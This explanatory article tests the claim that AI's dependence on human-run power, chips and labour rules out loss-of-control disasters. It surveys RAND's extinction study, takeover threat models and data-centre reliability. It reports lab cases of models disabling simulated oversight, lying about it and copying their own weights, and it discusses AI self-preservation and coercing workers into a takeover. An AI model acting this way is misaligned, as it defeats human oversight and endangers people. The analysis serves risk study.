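# AI's dependence on human-run infrastructure and what it limits in loss-of-control scenarios

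## The dependence argument and what it assumes

The dependence argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot cause mass harm against human wishes, because people build, maintain and control everything it acts through. Sceptics raise it against scenarios in which AI systems escape human control and kill very many people, or take decisive power over human affairs (known as takeover). Its starting point is hard to dispute, since AI is software and has no hands or power supply of its own. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what a running AI system physically needs, and on who decides, when the danger arises, whether the system gets it.

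### From stored numbers to a physical effect

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that over 100 experts helped prepare, describes a weight as the strength of one connection between the simple processing units of a neural network. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs well. Between uses, the weights sit in files on a storage drive and do nothing.

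To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, usually in a data centre. The chips receive a request over a network, combine it with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produce text, an image or a command for another program. This takes electricity and cooling. If the power fails, the computation stops, but the weight files survive, as do any copies on other machines. Switching an AI off for good therefore means stopping every running copy and preventing anyone from starting a new one.

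An AI's output changes nothing outside the computer until other software or a person acts on it. Safety engineers describe the full arrangement as a control loop, in which a controller issues a command, an actuator (a device such as a motor, valve or switch that turns a signal into a physical effect) carries it out, and a sensor reports what happened. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply this scheme to AI, which can be the controller or part of what the loop is meant to control.

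Suppose the output is an instruction to open a particular water valve. It can reach the valve in three ways.

- **Through a connected machine.** Software passes the instruction over a network to an industrial control system, the computers that operate physical plant such as power grids, water works and factories. If the sender has permission, the control system signals a motor and the valve turns. Nobody acts at that moment. People acted earlier, when they wired the valve, joined it to a network and set the permissions.
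- **Through a robot.** The instruction goes to a machine that has to find the valve, move to it, grip the wheel and turn it. A robot can reach valves that nobody ever wired, but each of those steps can fail, and someone has to charge and repair the robot.
- **Through a person.** The instruction arrives as a work order, and a maintenance worker walks over and opens the valve. The worker could refuse, but has a reason to refuse only if something about the order looks wrong. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI gave the example of a warehouse where staff already pick and pack goods at a computer's direction. A rogue system in charge of that computer could ship what it liked, and the staff would see an ordinary shift.

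What an AI's output can affect depends more on the setting than on the model. Bengio and colleagues emphasize the systems the AI interacts with, the channels open to it (such as an internet connection or rented computing power) and the actions it is authorized to take. A customer service chatbot and an agent with access to cloud infrastructure may run on the same weights but differ greatly in what they can affect.

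### What loss of control means

Loss of control, in the broad sense, occurs when AI systems act outside human control in ways their developers and users did not intend. A rogue AI is a system responsible for such an event. Published definitions are often narrower. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both AI systems that actively undermine control and people who passively cede it.

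The distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" is important here, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification of incidents on it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, reporting three degrees of loss of control from earlier work: deviation (little harm, easily stopped), bounded loss of control (severe harm that people can still interrupt) and strict loss of control (severe harm that they cannot easily interrupt). The dependence argument is strongest against the strict kind, since it seems that people can eventually stop a system that needs human supplies. It is much weaker against the bounded kind, because a mass-casualty disaster could happen even if people regained control within a week.

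In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote, "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks." In laboratory settings, models had disabled simulated oversight and, in at least one study, copied what they had been told were their own weights to a new server. But they failed on long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. The judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the agent incidents of summer 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* repeated the judgement in September 2026 and, a few lines later, pointed to recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

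Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies and call loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. Neither assessment can be used to describe the systems running in October 2026.

### The argument in premises

Put as strongly as possible, the dependence argument runs as follows.

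1. An AI system produces physical effects only through machines, people and institutions.
2. It keeps running only while it has power, working chips, repairs and replacement parts.
3. People build, maintain and control all of these things.
4. People can therefore withhold them from any AI that acts against human wishes.
5. Without them, the AI can neither affect the physical world nor go on running.
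6. So AI cannot cause mass harm against human wishes.

This version of the argument does not depend on AI being stupid or harmless. A system that could outthink every living engineer would still need somebody's lorry to move steel. The argument is attractive because the sceptic does not have to forecast how capable AI will become.

The political economist Blair Fix defends a version that relies on premise 2. In *No AI does not pose an existential risk to humanity* (Economics from the Top Down, 2023), he argues that minds cannot exist without bodies and that only eons of evolution have ever produced a body that sustains itself. A machine that simulates a mind, he writes, is "completely dependent on a body that humans maintain". This is a strong point about how long an AI could last alone, but it does not establish that the people maintaining the body would know what the machine was doing,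 or would stop it.

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, puts more weight on premise 1. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, which argues that AI systems no smarter than people could still come to outnumber them and control more resources. Lee supposes that an AI has a trillion dollars and the virtual labour of a million workers, and asks how it would build an army. He argues that large factories would need permits, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Recruits with the right skills would work out what they were making, and some would report it. A remote island would have no port, and a government would notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

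This is a persuasive case against secret rearmament, but it barely covers harms that need no army, and Lee concedes that a superintelligent system might think of something he cannot. He also treats human control of the physical world as something to protect, and his remedy is to keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. On that reading, premise 3 partly describes a policy that people would have to maintain.

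Other defenders argue from incentives. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a forum post, argues that AI systems would lose their electricity if humans disappeared, so "only suicidal AIs" would attack. The blogger apxhard, in *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, adds that people are hard to predict and conflict is risky, so an AI's safest course is to keep people happy. He dismisses as insane the idea that an AI could replace its entire support infrastructure with robots in a single step.

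### Two kinds of dependence

Premises 1 and 2 describe different needs, and a scenario can meet one without the other. Dependence for action is an AI's need for machines or people to produce a physical effect. Dependence for survival is its need for power, working chips, repair and replacement to keep running. A model on a server with no outside connection may have secure power for years but no way to produce a physical effect. If a model has access to a badly protected waterworks, it may have plenty of ways to do harm even though it could not keep running for a month without human technicians.

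The two kinds of dependence also work on different timescales. Dependence for action limits what an AI can do at each step. Dependence for survival limits how long it can carry on, and has an effect only once something runs out or breaks. An attack that takes an afternoon needs electricity only for that afternoon. But to exterminate humanity, an AI would have to keep functioning with nobody left to support it, one of the requirements that Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND lists in Scientific American. Only a self-sufficient AI would be entirely free of dependence for survival, meaning one that could, with its physical infrastructure, maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when such an AI might arrive.

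### Built by people, controlled by people

Premise 3 groups building, maintaining and controlling together, but different people can do each. Factory workers built a stolen car and a mechanic maintains it, but the thief drives it. The same is true of a cloud account opened with a stolen identity, or a pumping station whose passwords have leaked. Humans made all of this equipment, but that doesn't help the owner while someone else controls it.

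Only present control supports premise 4, because nobody can withhold a machine that already follows someone else's instructions. Formal permission is weak evidence of that control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a system may have more technical access than its authorisation allows, and may also influence a person who holds the authority it lacks. Evidence for premise 3 has to concern passwords, network connections, monitoring and staff habits, not who manufactured the equipment.

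### What the argument leaves unstated

Premise 4 says that people *can* withhold support. The conclusion needs them to do it, and in time.

The dependence argument assumes that people would notice what an AI system was doing. Lee's robot factory is easy to spot, but much of what an AI system does is harder to see. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In one laboratory study, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about having done so. Most such behaviour was still crude, and researchers usually caught it. For the argument to hold, people must still be able to catch it as the systems improve.

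People would also have to agree to shut the AI down, because a rogue AI might need only one operator with enough chips who refused. Bengio and colleagues mention several reasons why someone might help an AI escape control, including malice, a belief that less human control would be good, and emotional attachment to the system. Nobody knows how common such people are. One of Lee's readers expected political enemies to unite instead at the first sign of a hostile AI. That could well happen, but only after the sign had appeared.

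An agreement to shut down an AI is useless if people cannot act on it. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down and still have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. If an AI balances a power grid and the engineers who once did so have retired, disconnecting it may black out a region. In that case, humans and the AI depend on each other.

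Timing is a separate problem because an AI need not stay active throughout a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that in a fragile enough system, one action could start failures that spread through existing connections after the AI has stopped. They reasonably require anyone who proposes such a case to name the first action, explain how the damage spreads and say which barriers would have to fail.

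The incentive version also assumes that the prospect of being shut down would deter the AI. The thesis of instrumental convergence, which Uuk and colleagues describe, gives this some support. It holds that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to preserve itself because continued operation helps with almost any objective. But survival is then only a means, so if a system can achieve its objective before the power fails, the threat of losing power gives it no reason to hold back. Nor would the threat deter a system that misjudged its own needs, or one following the orders of a person who did not care whether it survived. An AI that did take its survival into account might wait until it needed people less, in which case the threat would postpone a conflict only for as long as the dependence lasted.

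The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the general strategy "Oversight" in *AI Survival Stories*. It is one of four ways they think humanity might survive AI, and it requires that people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying them. They object that arbitrarily powerful AI demands arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms, and that reliability has limits. The reliability they require is very high because they are considering extremely powerful systems over thousands of years. Against a weaker system in a scenario set next year, imperfect detection and shutdown could be good enough.

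### "AI has no body"

The dependence argument is often shortened to the claim that AI cannot hurt anyone because it has no body. Sienicki and Sienicki reply that a body is only one of several channels of influence, which also include software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators, and that some AI systems already run inside machines that sense and move. They cite experiments in which language models learned to call outside programs and use the results, but caution that tool use under test conditions does not show that a model could reliably operate critical infrastructure. Their reply refutes the short version but not the full argument, because each of those other channels also relies on equipment or people that someone might withhold.

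The first step in judging the longer argument against a particular scenario is to specify the outcome, because extinction, a takeover that leaves people alive and a disaster with millions of deaths require different things. The second is to identify which people and supplies would have to keep the AI running for as long as that outcome takes. The third is to work out how the AI could act, starting with machines that already accept commands over a network, then people who might carry out instructions, then robots that could replace those people. The next two steps are to ask whether anyone could cut the system off before the harm was complete, and then who is answerable for the AI and the equipment, since a clear duty gives somebody a reason to watch and the authority to act. The last step is to correct all the earlier answers for how fast the dependence is shrinking, because a limit that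 holds this year may be gone by the date of the scenario.

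## Define the outcome, because different outcomes have different requirements

People who argue about AI "doom" often mean different things by it. Axios noted that some mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes similar probabilities for different events. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, gave a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going very wrong "on the scale of human civilization", including through deliberate misuse.

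Amadori and colleagues group the most pessimistic experts under an "extinction doctrine", which they acknowledge includes futures in which people survive under permanent subjugation. They defend the label partly by arguing that these futures are about as bad and as irreversible as extinction. Grouping the outcomes this way may be reasonable for deciding how much to worry, but it does not work for judging the dependence argument, because subjugated people can still repair power lines. Karnofsky's essay on AI defeating humanity, which Lee was answering, likewise defines defeat as an outcome in which people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", though only the first of these deprives the AI of its workforce.

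Four outcomes cover most of the scenarios in dispute. In a serious disruption, essential services such as power, payments or hospitals fail over a wide area, but deaths stay far below a million. Mass death means millions or billions die while others survive. A takeover may or may not leave people alive. Extinction means everyone dies. The table lists the minimum each outcome would require. The times in it are rough orders of magnitude, not forecasts.

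| Outcome | Machines needed | Human help needed | Need to survive without people | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption | Equipment that already accepts commands over a network | Possibly none at the time | None | Hours to weeks |
| Mass death | Equipment or weapons able to harm millions of people | Some on most routes, possibly from people who do not know the purpose | None while enough people remain to run essential services | Days to months, plus preparation |
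| Takeover | Enough to defeat or deter organised resistance | A great deal, for as long as robots cannot do the work | None while people keep working | Months to years, then continuous control |
| Extinction | Some means of reaching every surviving community | A great deal at first, none by the end | Yes, at least until the last survivors are dead | Probably years |

A takeover might kill very few people, and a failed attempt at one might kill millions, so the rows do not form a single scale. They differ most in whether the AI needs to survive without people, which is unavoidable only for extinction.

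### RAND's test of the extinction claim

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025, is the most detailed attempt to work out what extinction would take. Vermeer also described the project for a general audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The three researchers set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are adaptable, numerous and spread across the planet. They did not count societal collapse as extinction, however many people died in it. They considered whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and left aside whether it would want to.

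One convincing scenario would be enough to refute a hypothesis of this form, but proving it is almost impossible, because even if three scenarios fail, there may be a fourth that nobody has considered. The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change (in the form of malicious geoengineering) because people already commonly regard these as existential threats.

RAND researchers "could find no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). They considered a government that builds AI into its launch decisions, an AI that deceives the officials who make those decisions, and an AI that gains unauthorised control of the systems. But much of the finding depends on what would happen after a launch. Even in the catastrophe of an AI somehow firing all of the world's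 more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects survivors, because people live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

The RAND team could not determine whether a pathogen was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. An AI would need human assistants or generally capable robots for the physical work. It would also have to deal with communities that isolated themselves once the pandemic became obvious. By then, according to RAND, the infrastructure that AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would therefore lose the people who keep it running before the attack had killed everyone else.

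Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. RAND researchers concluded that mass production of gases with extreme warming potential could make the Earth uninhabitable, and called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They also found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in causing this. The gases would have to be made on an industrial scale without being caught by international monitoring, and production on that scale is much harder to hide than a computer program.

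The hypothesis therefore held in the nuclear case, was left undecided in the pathogen case and may have failed in the geoengineering case. Vermeer sums this up in Scientific American by saying that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, though "not absurd" to consider. That may slightly understate the risk, because the team mostly assessed the three threats separately. The Sociable reports that the RAND researchers accept that a capable adversary might combine methods. They add that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could follow a catastrophe that did not kill everyone.

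### The arithmetic of survivors

Vermeer's reasoning about pathogens relies on a simple calculation. Suppose a disease kills 99.99% of all people, far more than any known pandemic. The remaining 0.01% is one person in 10,000. With a world population of about 8.2 billion:

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 8,200 survivors, the death rate would have to rise to 99.9999%, or all but one person in a million. The last fractions of a per cent are the hardest to kill, because they are people in remote places or isolated indoors. A disease that kills 99.99% of the people it infects would kill a smaller share of the whole population if it didn't infect everyone.

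The number of survivors shows why extinction requires more than one attack. Somebody or something has to keep looking for survivors after the systems that supported the first attack have begun to fail. It is unclear whether the survivors would recover. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million people would have about a hundred left, with no working water supply and perhaps no doctor.

### Four capabilities, and which outcomes need them

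From the three cases, the RAND team drew up a list of what an AI would need to cause extinction:

1. an objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough;
4. the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

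Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The list combines both kinds of dependence. Control over physical systems and influence over people are needed for action, while the ability to operate without maintainers is needed for survival. That makes the list a useful test of whether an AI could cause extinction, but much too demanding for anything less. An AI that causes a disaster with five million deaths does not need to run without maintainers, because they are still at work when the harm happens, and most of them are at work afterwards.

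An AI may not need an objective of killing people either. The RAND report included that requirement because exterminating a dispersed species takes sustained, deliberate effort. A system could cause five million deaths as a side effect of pursuing something else, or on a person's orders. It would also need less deception if the harm were fast enough, since it would have less to conceal and for less time. Some route to a physical effect is the only requirement that applies to every outcome.

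### Why killing everyone would defeat an AI that still needs people

RAND's study is about ability, while the incentive version of the dependence argument is about motive. A post from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, develops this version in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known scenario in which everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead". The post points out that both sides can lose a conflict. An AI that killed everyone today would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips.

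This assumes that the AI has long-term goals and must keep running, or leave successors, to achieve them. Killing everyone would then defeat those goals, unless the AI could already replace the people it depended on.

AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might be able to work out how to do all those jobs itself, but says that it could not be confident of this without practice and would otherwise be risking its future on untested skills. Practice would be conspicuous, because people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI might instead persuade or coerce the specialists it needed, but they work for many firms in many countries, so it would need far more than a handful of well-placed helpers.

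One reader fairly objected that the post never seriously tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks partial solutions. This reader was more interested in how much longer than "zero days" an AI would need people. The simplest partial solution is for the AI to leave the necessary people alive, which rules out extinction for now but very few other outcomes.

AI Impacts acknowledges an exception to the argument. An AI without long-term goals has no long-term future to protect, so the prospect of its own breakdown would not deter it. AI Impacts adds that such an AI would also have less reason to attack, because long-term goals are what make seizing resources worthwhile. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of an AI that has five minutes to get the coffee. Taking over the world would not help it do so if the takeover needed more than five minutes.

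Short horizons thus weaken both the deterrent and the motive, but not necessarily equally. For example, an AI that cares only about results over the next two years, and runs on equipment that would last three, would have time to benefit from a violent seizure of resources and no reason to care who will make the replacement chips. In other cases, destruction is itself the goal. AI Impacts mentions human murder-suicides and considers the AI equivalent a real problem, though a smaller one than killing for power. Such an AI would only have to outlast its victims, rather than maintain itself forever, although the early infrastructure failures that RAND expected could still stop it.

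The self-defeat argument is much weaker for mass death short of extinction. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and power grids and chip factories kept operating. An AI that depends on people does not need all of them, and its supplies are seriously threatened only when deaths or disorder reach the particular workers and firms that provide them.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on extinction risks, thinks RAND considered the wrong sequence of events. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it argues that those who seize power seldom begin by killing all their subjects. Instead, they show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which a country of 9 million surrendered. The bombing killed roughly 0.01% of the population,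 whereas Vermeer considers an attack that leaves only 0.01% of people alive.

The Observatory adds that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It might manipulate beliefs so thoroughly that few people resisted, or steal money and hire people to do whatever physical work it needed. The group also objects that an advanced AI would not be limited to the three threats RAND studied.

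The Rotterdam example supports part of this, because it shows that a takeover can involve few deaths relative to the population. But the figure excludes deaths in the rest of the five-day campaign, and the bombing was persuasive because German troops were already in the country and more bombers could follow. A takeover that kills few people can still require substantial force. An AI would need its own equivalent of that army, which returns to Lee's question of how it could raise one without anyone noticing.

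A commenter on the post gave a different reply, that the Observatory had changed the question. The commenter argued that RAND deliberately chose to examine whether particular techniques could kill everyone, and that a nuclear arsenal is no more capable of this when an AI is in control. The commenter also wanted to see a concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory's side responded that control makes every technique easier, because a ruler can order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext, and is in no hurry.

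The commenter is right on the narrow question. Vermeer and his colleagues answered what they asked, and an objection about takeover does not show an error in their survivor counts. But the Observatory has the stronger argument about how far the result extends. RAND's constraints mostly apply to an attack on a world in which people are still free to notice, hide and fight back. An AI that already ruled would have less need to hide its factories and could spend decades building machines to replace its human workers. Takeover is therefore the hard step in the Observatory's scenario, and the post offers little explanation of how an AI would achieve it. The group admits that its account is speculative and that calculation would do little to settle the matter.

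### Takeover while people still do the work

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, separates takeover from extinction more carefully. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), first published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she argues that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But she thinks they could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it "while still depending on humans for key physical tasks". They might also manipulate or force people into building the infrastructure that would end this dependence.

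An AI could depend on human workers and still hold power over them. Dictators rely on other people to grow food and repair power stations, and they stay in power as long as those people keep working. Dependence gives workers leverage only if enough of them can refuse together, and it doesn't guarantee that they would. Whether they could do so against an AI depends on what it can monitor, threaten and offer.

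Cotra asked Lee about an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee thought the number would be more like tens of millions, because someone has to be present at each mine and along each cable route. He agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing willing people, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. He did not think people would put up with it, and hoped they would not. Even if a thousand workers were enough, the AI would still have a reason to keep some people alive.

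Some forecasters therefore expect a long gap between the two outcomes. Amadori and colleagues quote a social media post in which the researcher David Dalrymple put extinction 10 to 20 years away, but an irrecoverable loss of control only 1 to 5 years away. He expected humans to lose control through economic competition or psychological influence, neither of which requires a robot army. These dates are one person's judgement, but they show how someone can take AI's dependence on humans for survival seriously and still worry about the next few years.

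What would happen to people after a takeover is even more uncertain. Ryan Greenblatt attempts an estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls low-effort and very speculative. He assumes that AI systems have seized effectively all power, and excludes power they obtained through deals with people that they largely honoured. On that assumption, he puts the chance of extinction within 300 years at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects an average of about 35% of people to die. Together these give an expected death toll of about half of those now living:

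0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, in which AI systems with no interest in people make the planet uninhabitable while building on it. That danger comes after the AI has stopped needing human labour. He gives deaths from the takeover itself only a 5% chance of ending in extinction if industrial expansion has not already caused it. Weaker AI systems might kill more people than stronger ones, since they would find it harder to secure power by other means, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many. But sparing people might help an AI keep human allies while it still needed them.

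The result depends heavily on a guess that AI systems would probably care at least slightly about keeping people alive. One reader who accepted much of Redwood Research's framework put the chance of this at no more than 10% to 15%, which would make extinction after takeover far more likely. No experiment can currently settle this disagreement. But in both views, takeover and extinction are separate events, and the survival of some people is not evidence that things went well.

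### The mistake of treating survival as safety

An AI that could not kill everyone could still cause a catastrophe. Overlooking this is the usual mistake, and an easy one to make, because extinction attracts headlines and is the outcome against which the dependence argument is strongest. In Vermeer's example of a 99.99% lethal disease, 820,000 people survive and more than 8.199 billion die. RAND's definition correctly records this as a failure to cause extinction, but it would still be a public safety catastrophe.

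Vermeer does not make this mistake. He describes an AI-initiated nuclear war as cataclysmic, and he recommends AI safety research even to people who reject the extinction argument, partly because the research would also reduce lesser harms that are more certain to occur. He opposes halting AI development to avoid extinction because people value the benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. But a case for or against a halt also has to consider mass death and takeover, which his study did not set out to measure.

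Evidence that an AI could black out a region, or even kill a million people, also does not show that it could find the inhabitants of every remote island while keeping its own machines running. Someone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to account for those later stages. A sceptic who relies on the AI's need for power and repairs has to show that this need would limit the AI before the harm was complete.

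## Count the people and supplies that keep AI running

Every AI system in use today would eventually stop running without people to look after it, and how soon depends on which people stop working. If the staff of power stations and grid control rooms walked out, most data centres would probably lose power within days. If every chip factory closed, the chips already installed could run for years. An AI that needs to keep running after its first supply fails must have someone or something to replace that supply.

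Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW), or roughly the output of 55 large nuclear reactors. AI accounts for only part of this. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) puts data centres' share of the world's electricity at about 1.5%. Large sites have typically needed tens of megawatts, but developers are now building at gigawatt scale. One campus planned for Abu Dhabi would need 5 GW, about an eleventh of the 2025 average for all the world's data centres.

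### What people do at each layer

The AI production stack is the chain of mines, factories, power plants, data centres and workers that makes AI hardware and keeps it running. The table gives a rough estimate of how long existing AI systems would run if everyone in one layer of the stack suddenly stopped work while the other layers carried on.

| Layer | What people do there now | How long AI would run if they stopped |
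|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Balance the grid, answer alarms, deliver fuel, repair lines | Hours to days on most grids, perhaps weeks near a hydroelectric dam |
| Cooling | Maintain pumps, fans and chillers, treat water | Perhaps weeks or months until a critical part fails, then minutes |
| Network | Replace switches, mend cables | Months or years within a data centre, though outside connections may fail sooner |
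| Repair | Trace faults, replace broken parts | Months or years, on a shrinking number of machines |
| Spare parts | Make, store and deliver components | Months or years, depending on stocks |
| Chip factories | Adjust and mend the production machines | Years |
| Factory equipment | Build and service the machines that make chips | Years |
| Mining | Extract fuel and minerals | Days to months for fuel, years for minerals |

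In practice the layers fail together. A blackout stops the cooling pumps, and a fuel shortage stops the lorries that bring spare parts. The separate times for each layer are still useful for deciding which layer to examine first.

### Electricity

*When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails* gives a plant-by-plant estimate of how long the North American grid would run unattended. Una, an engineer with long experience of power stations, wrote it for the newspaper column The Straight Dope in answer to a reader's lighthearted question, but the engineering is serious.

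Coal plants would shut down early. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold 8 to 24 hours' supply. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Una expects many unattended coal plants to disconnect automatically within 12 to 18 hours. Gas turbines need less attention, and one plant where Una worked ran for three days at a time with almost none. But the pipelines that supply gas would probably lose pressure in one to three days. Nuclear plants might last from a few days to a week. Most hydroelectric plants would last days or weeks, because they run on water already stored behind the dam.

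But these plants share a grid, so the ones that fail first can shut down others that would have kept running. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants went offline within a few hours, even though operators were working to contain the damage. Una therefore guesses that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours and only a few sites would still have it after a week.

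This is an old, informal guess by one engineer. At the time, coal produced about 51% of American electricity. It now produces far less, and gas has replaced much of it, which might keep the power on a day or two longer in some places. National Geographic also estimates that fossil-fuel plants would run for 24 hours or less without a continuous fuel supply. Nobody has tested either estimate by leaving a grid unattended, but electricity would outlast the chips only if both estimates were too low by a factor of hundreds.

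If staff were lost gradually rather than suddenly, operators would have time to split the grid into independent islands and cut off areas that no longer needed power. Una thought coal plants had perhaps 45 to 60 days' fuel on site, which they might stretch to six months or more at reduced output, and nuclear plants could run for a year or more before refuelling. All of this requires skilled people to stay at work.

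Keeping the power on might not require many people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the trade magazine POWER reported that a few dozen employees are often critical to supplying electricity to hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. Electric Energy Online describes control rooms with more than a dozen operators each, working round the clock in three shifts, with at least one duplicate room elsewhere. The Electricity Forum's *America's Electricity is Safe From the Coronavirus—for Now* reported that PJM, which coordinates the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, had about 80% of its 750 full-time staff working from home but always kept a skeleton crew in its control centres.

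These numbers don't include the crews who mend lines and deliver fuel. They also don't show how many employees a utility can lose before it can no longer perform critical functions, which *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* lists as a question for future research.

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* describes a hypothetical pandemic in which too few workers are available to repair storm damage, so small blackouts accumulate over several weeks. An imbalance between supply and demand then causes power stations to shut down automatically, and they lack the staff to restart. Telephones, water and fuel extraction fail next, followed by deliveries of the parts needed to repair the grid. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) proposes ways to avoid this, such as protective equipment and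 safe on-site housing for vital workers. If such plans succeeded, they would also keep data centres powered, which could benefit an AI that had started the pandemic.

Most large data centres have backup power, usually batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators with fuel for a day or so. This covers a short blackout, but in a longer one the data centre shuts down unless more fuel is delivered. A data centre with its own gas turbines still needs a working pipeline. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, but they take up a lot of space if they have to supply a large site.

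### Cooling and networks

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. If the air or liquid that carries the heat away stops moving, the chips slow down and then switch themselves off, usually within minutes. Cooling a large site may take millions of gallons of water a day. Cooling seldom causes trouble while staff maintain the equipment. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes only 2 of the 678 unexpected interruptions in a recurring training job at Meta to system cooling. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the main type of chip used for AI.) It is much less clear how long the pumps and chillers would run without maintenance.

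A network failure is less final, because an AI with its weights stored locally can keep running after someone cuts the outside cable. Inside the data centre, individual links rarely fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production figures from the Chinese company Alibaba showing that 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month. A cluster with 100,000 such links would still have 57 failures a month.

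### Interruptions are not dead chips

Reports from large AI clusters can give the impression that the hardware barely works. Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, call a failure rate of 0.01% "a daily guarantee" for a fleet of more than 10,000 GPUs. *MCCL* (2026) reports an estimate that a training job on 100,000 GPUs would fail in less than half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. The arithmetic is simple. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and with 100,000 links:

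43,800 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.44 hours, or about 26 minutes

Although the average link lasts five years, a training job fails much sooner because conventional training requires all the chips to work at the same time, so one fault stops the whole job. Running a finished AI is less easily interrupted because separate copies run on separate groups of chips, and a fault in one group leaves the others working.

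Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused around 78% of them. Yet only three required significant manual intervention by staff, and software handled the rest.

Salpekar and colleagues describe a newer Meta job that used about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server in both jobs held eight GPUs, the older job's rate was about 3.9, so reliability had improved. But at 100,000 GPUs, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to ten minutes, leaving only 44% of the time for useful training. Restarting only the affected part of the cluster raised this to 80%.

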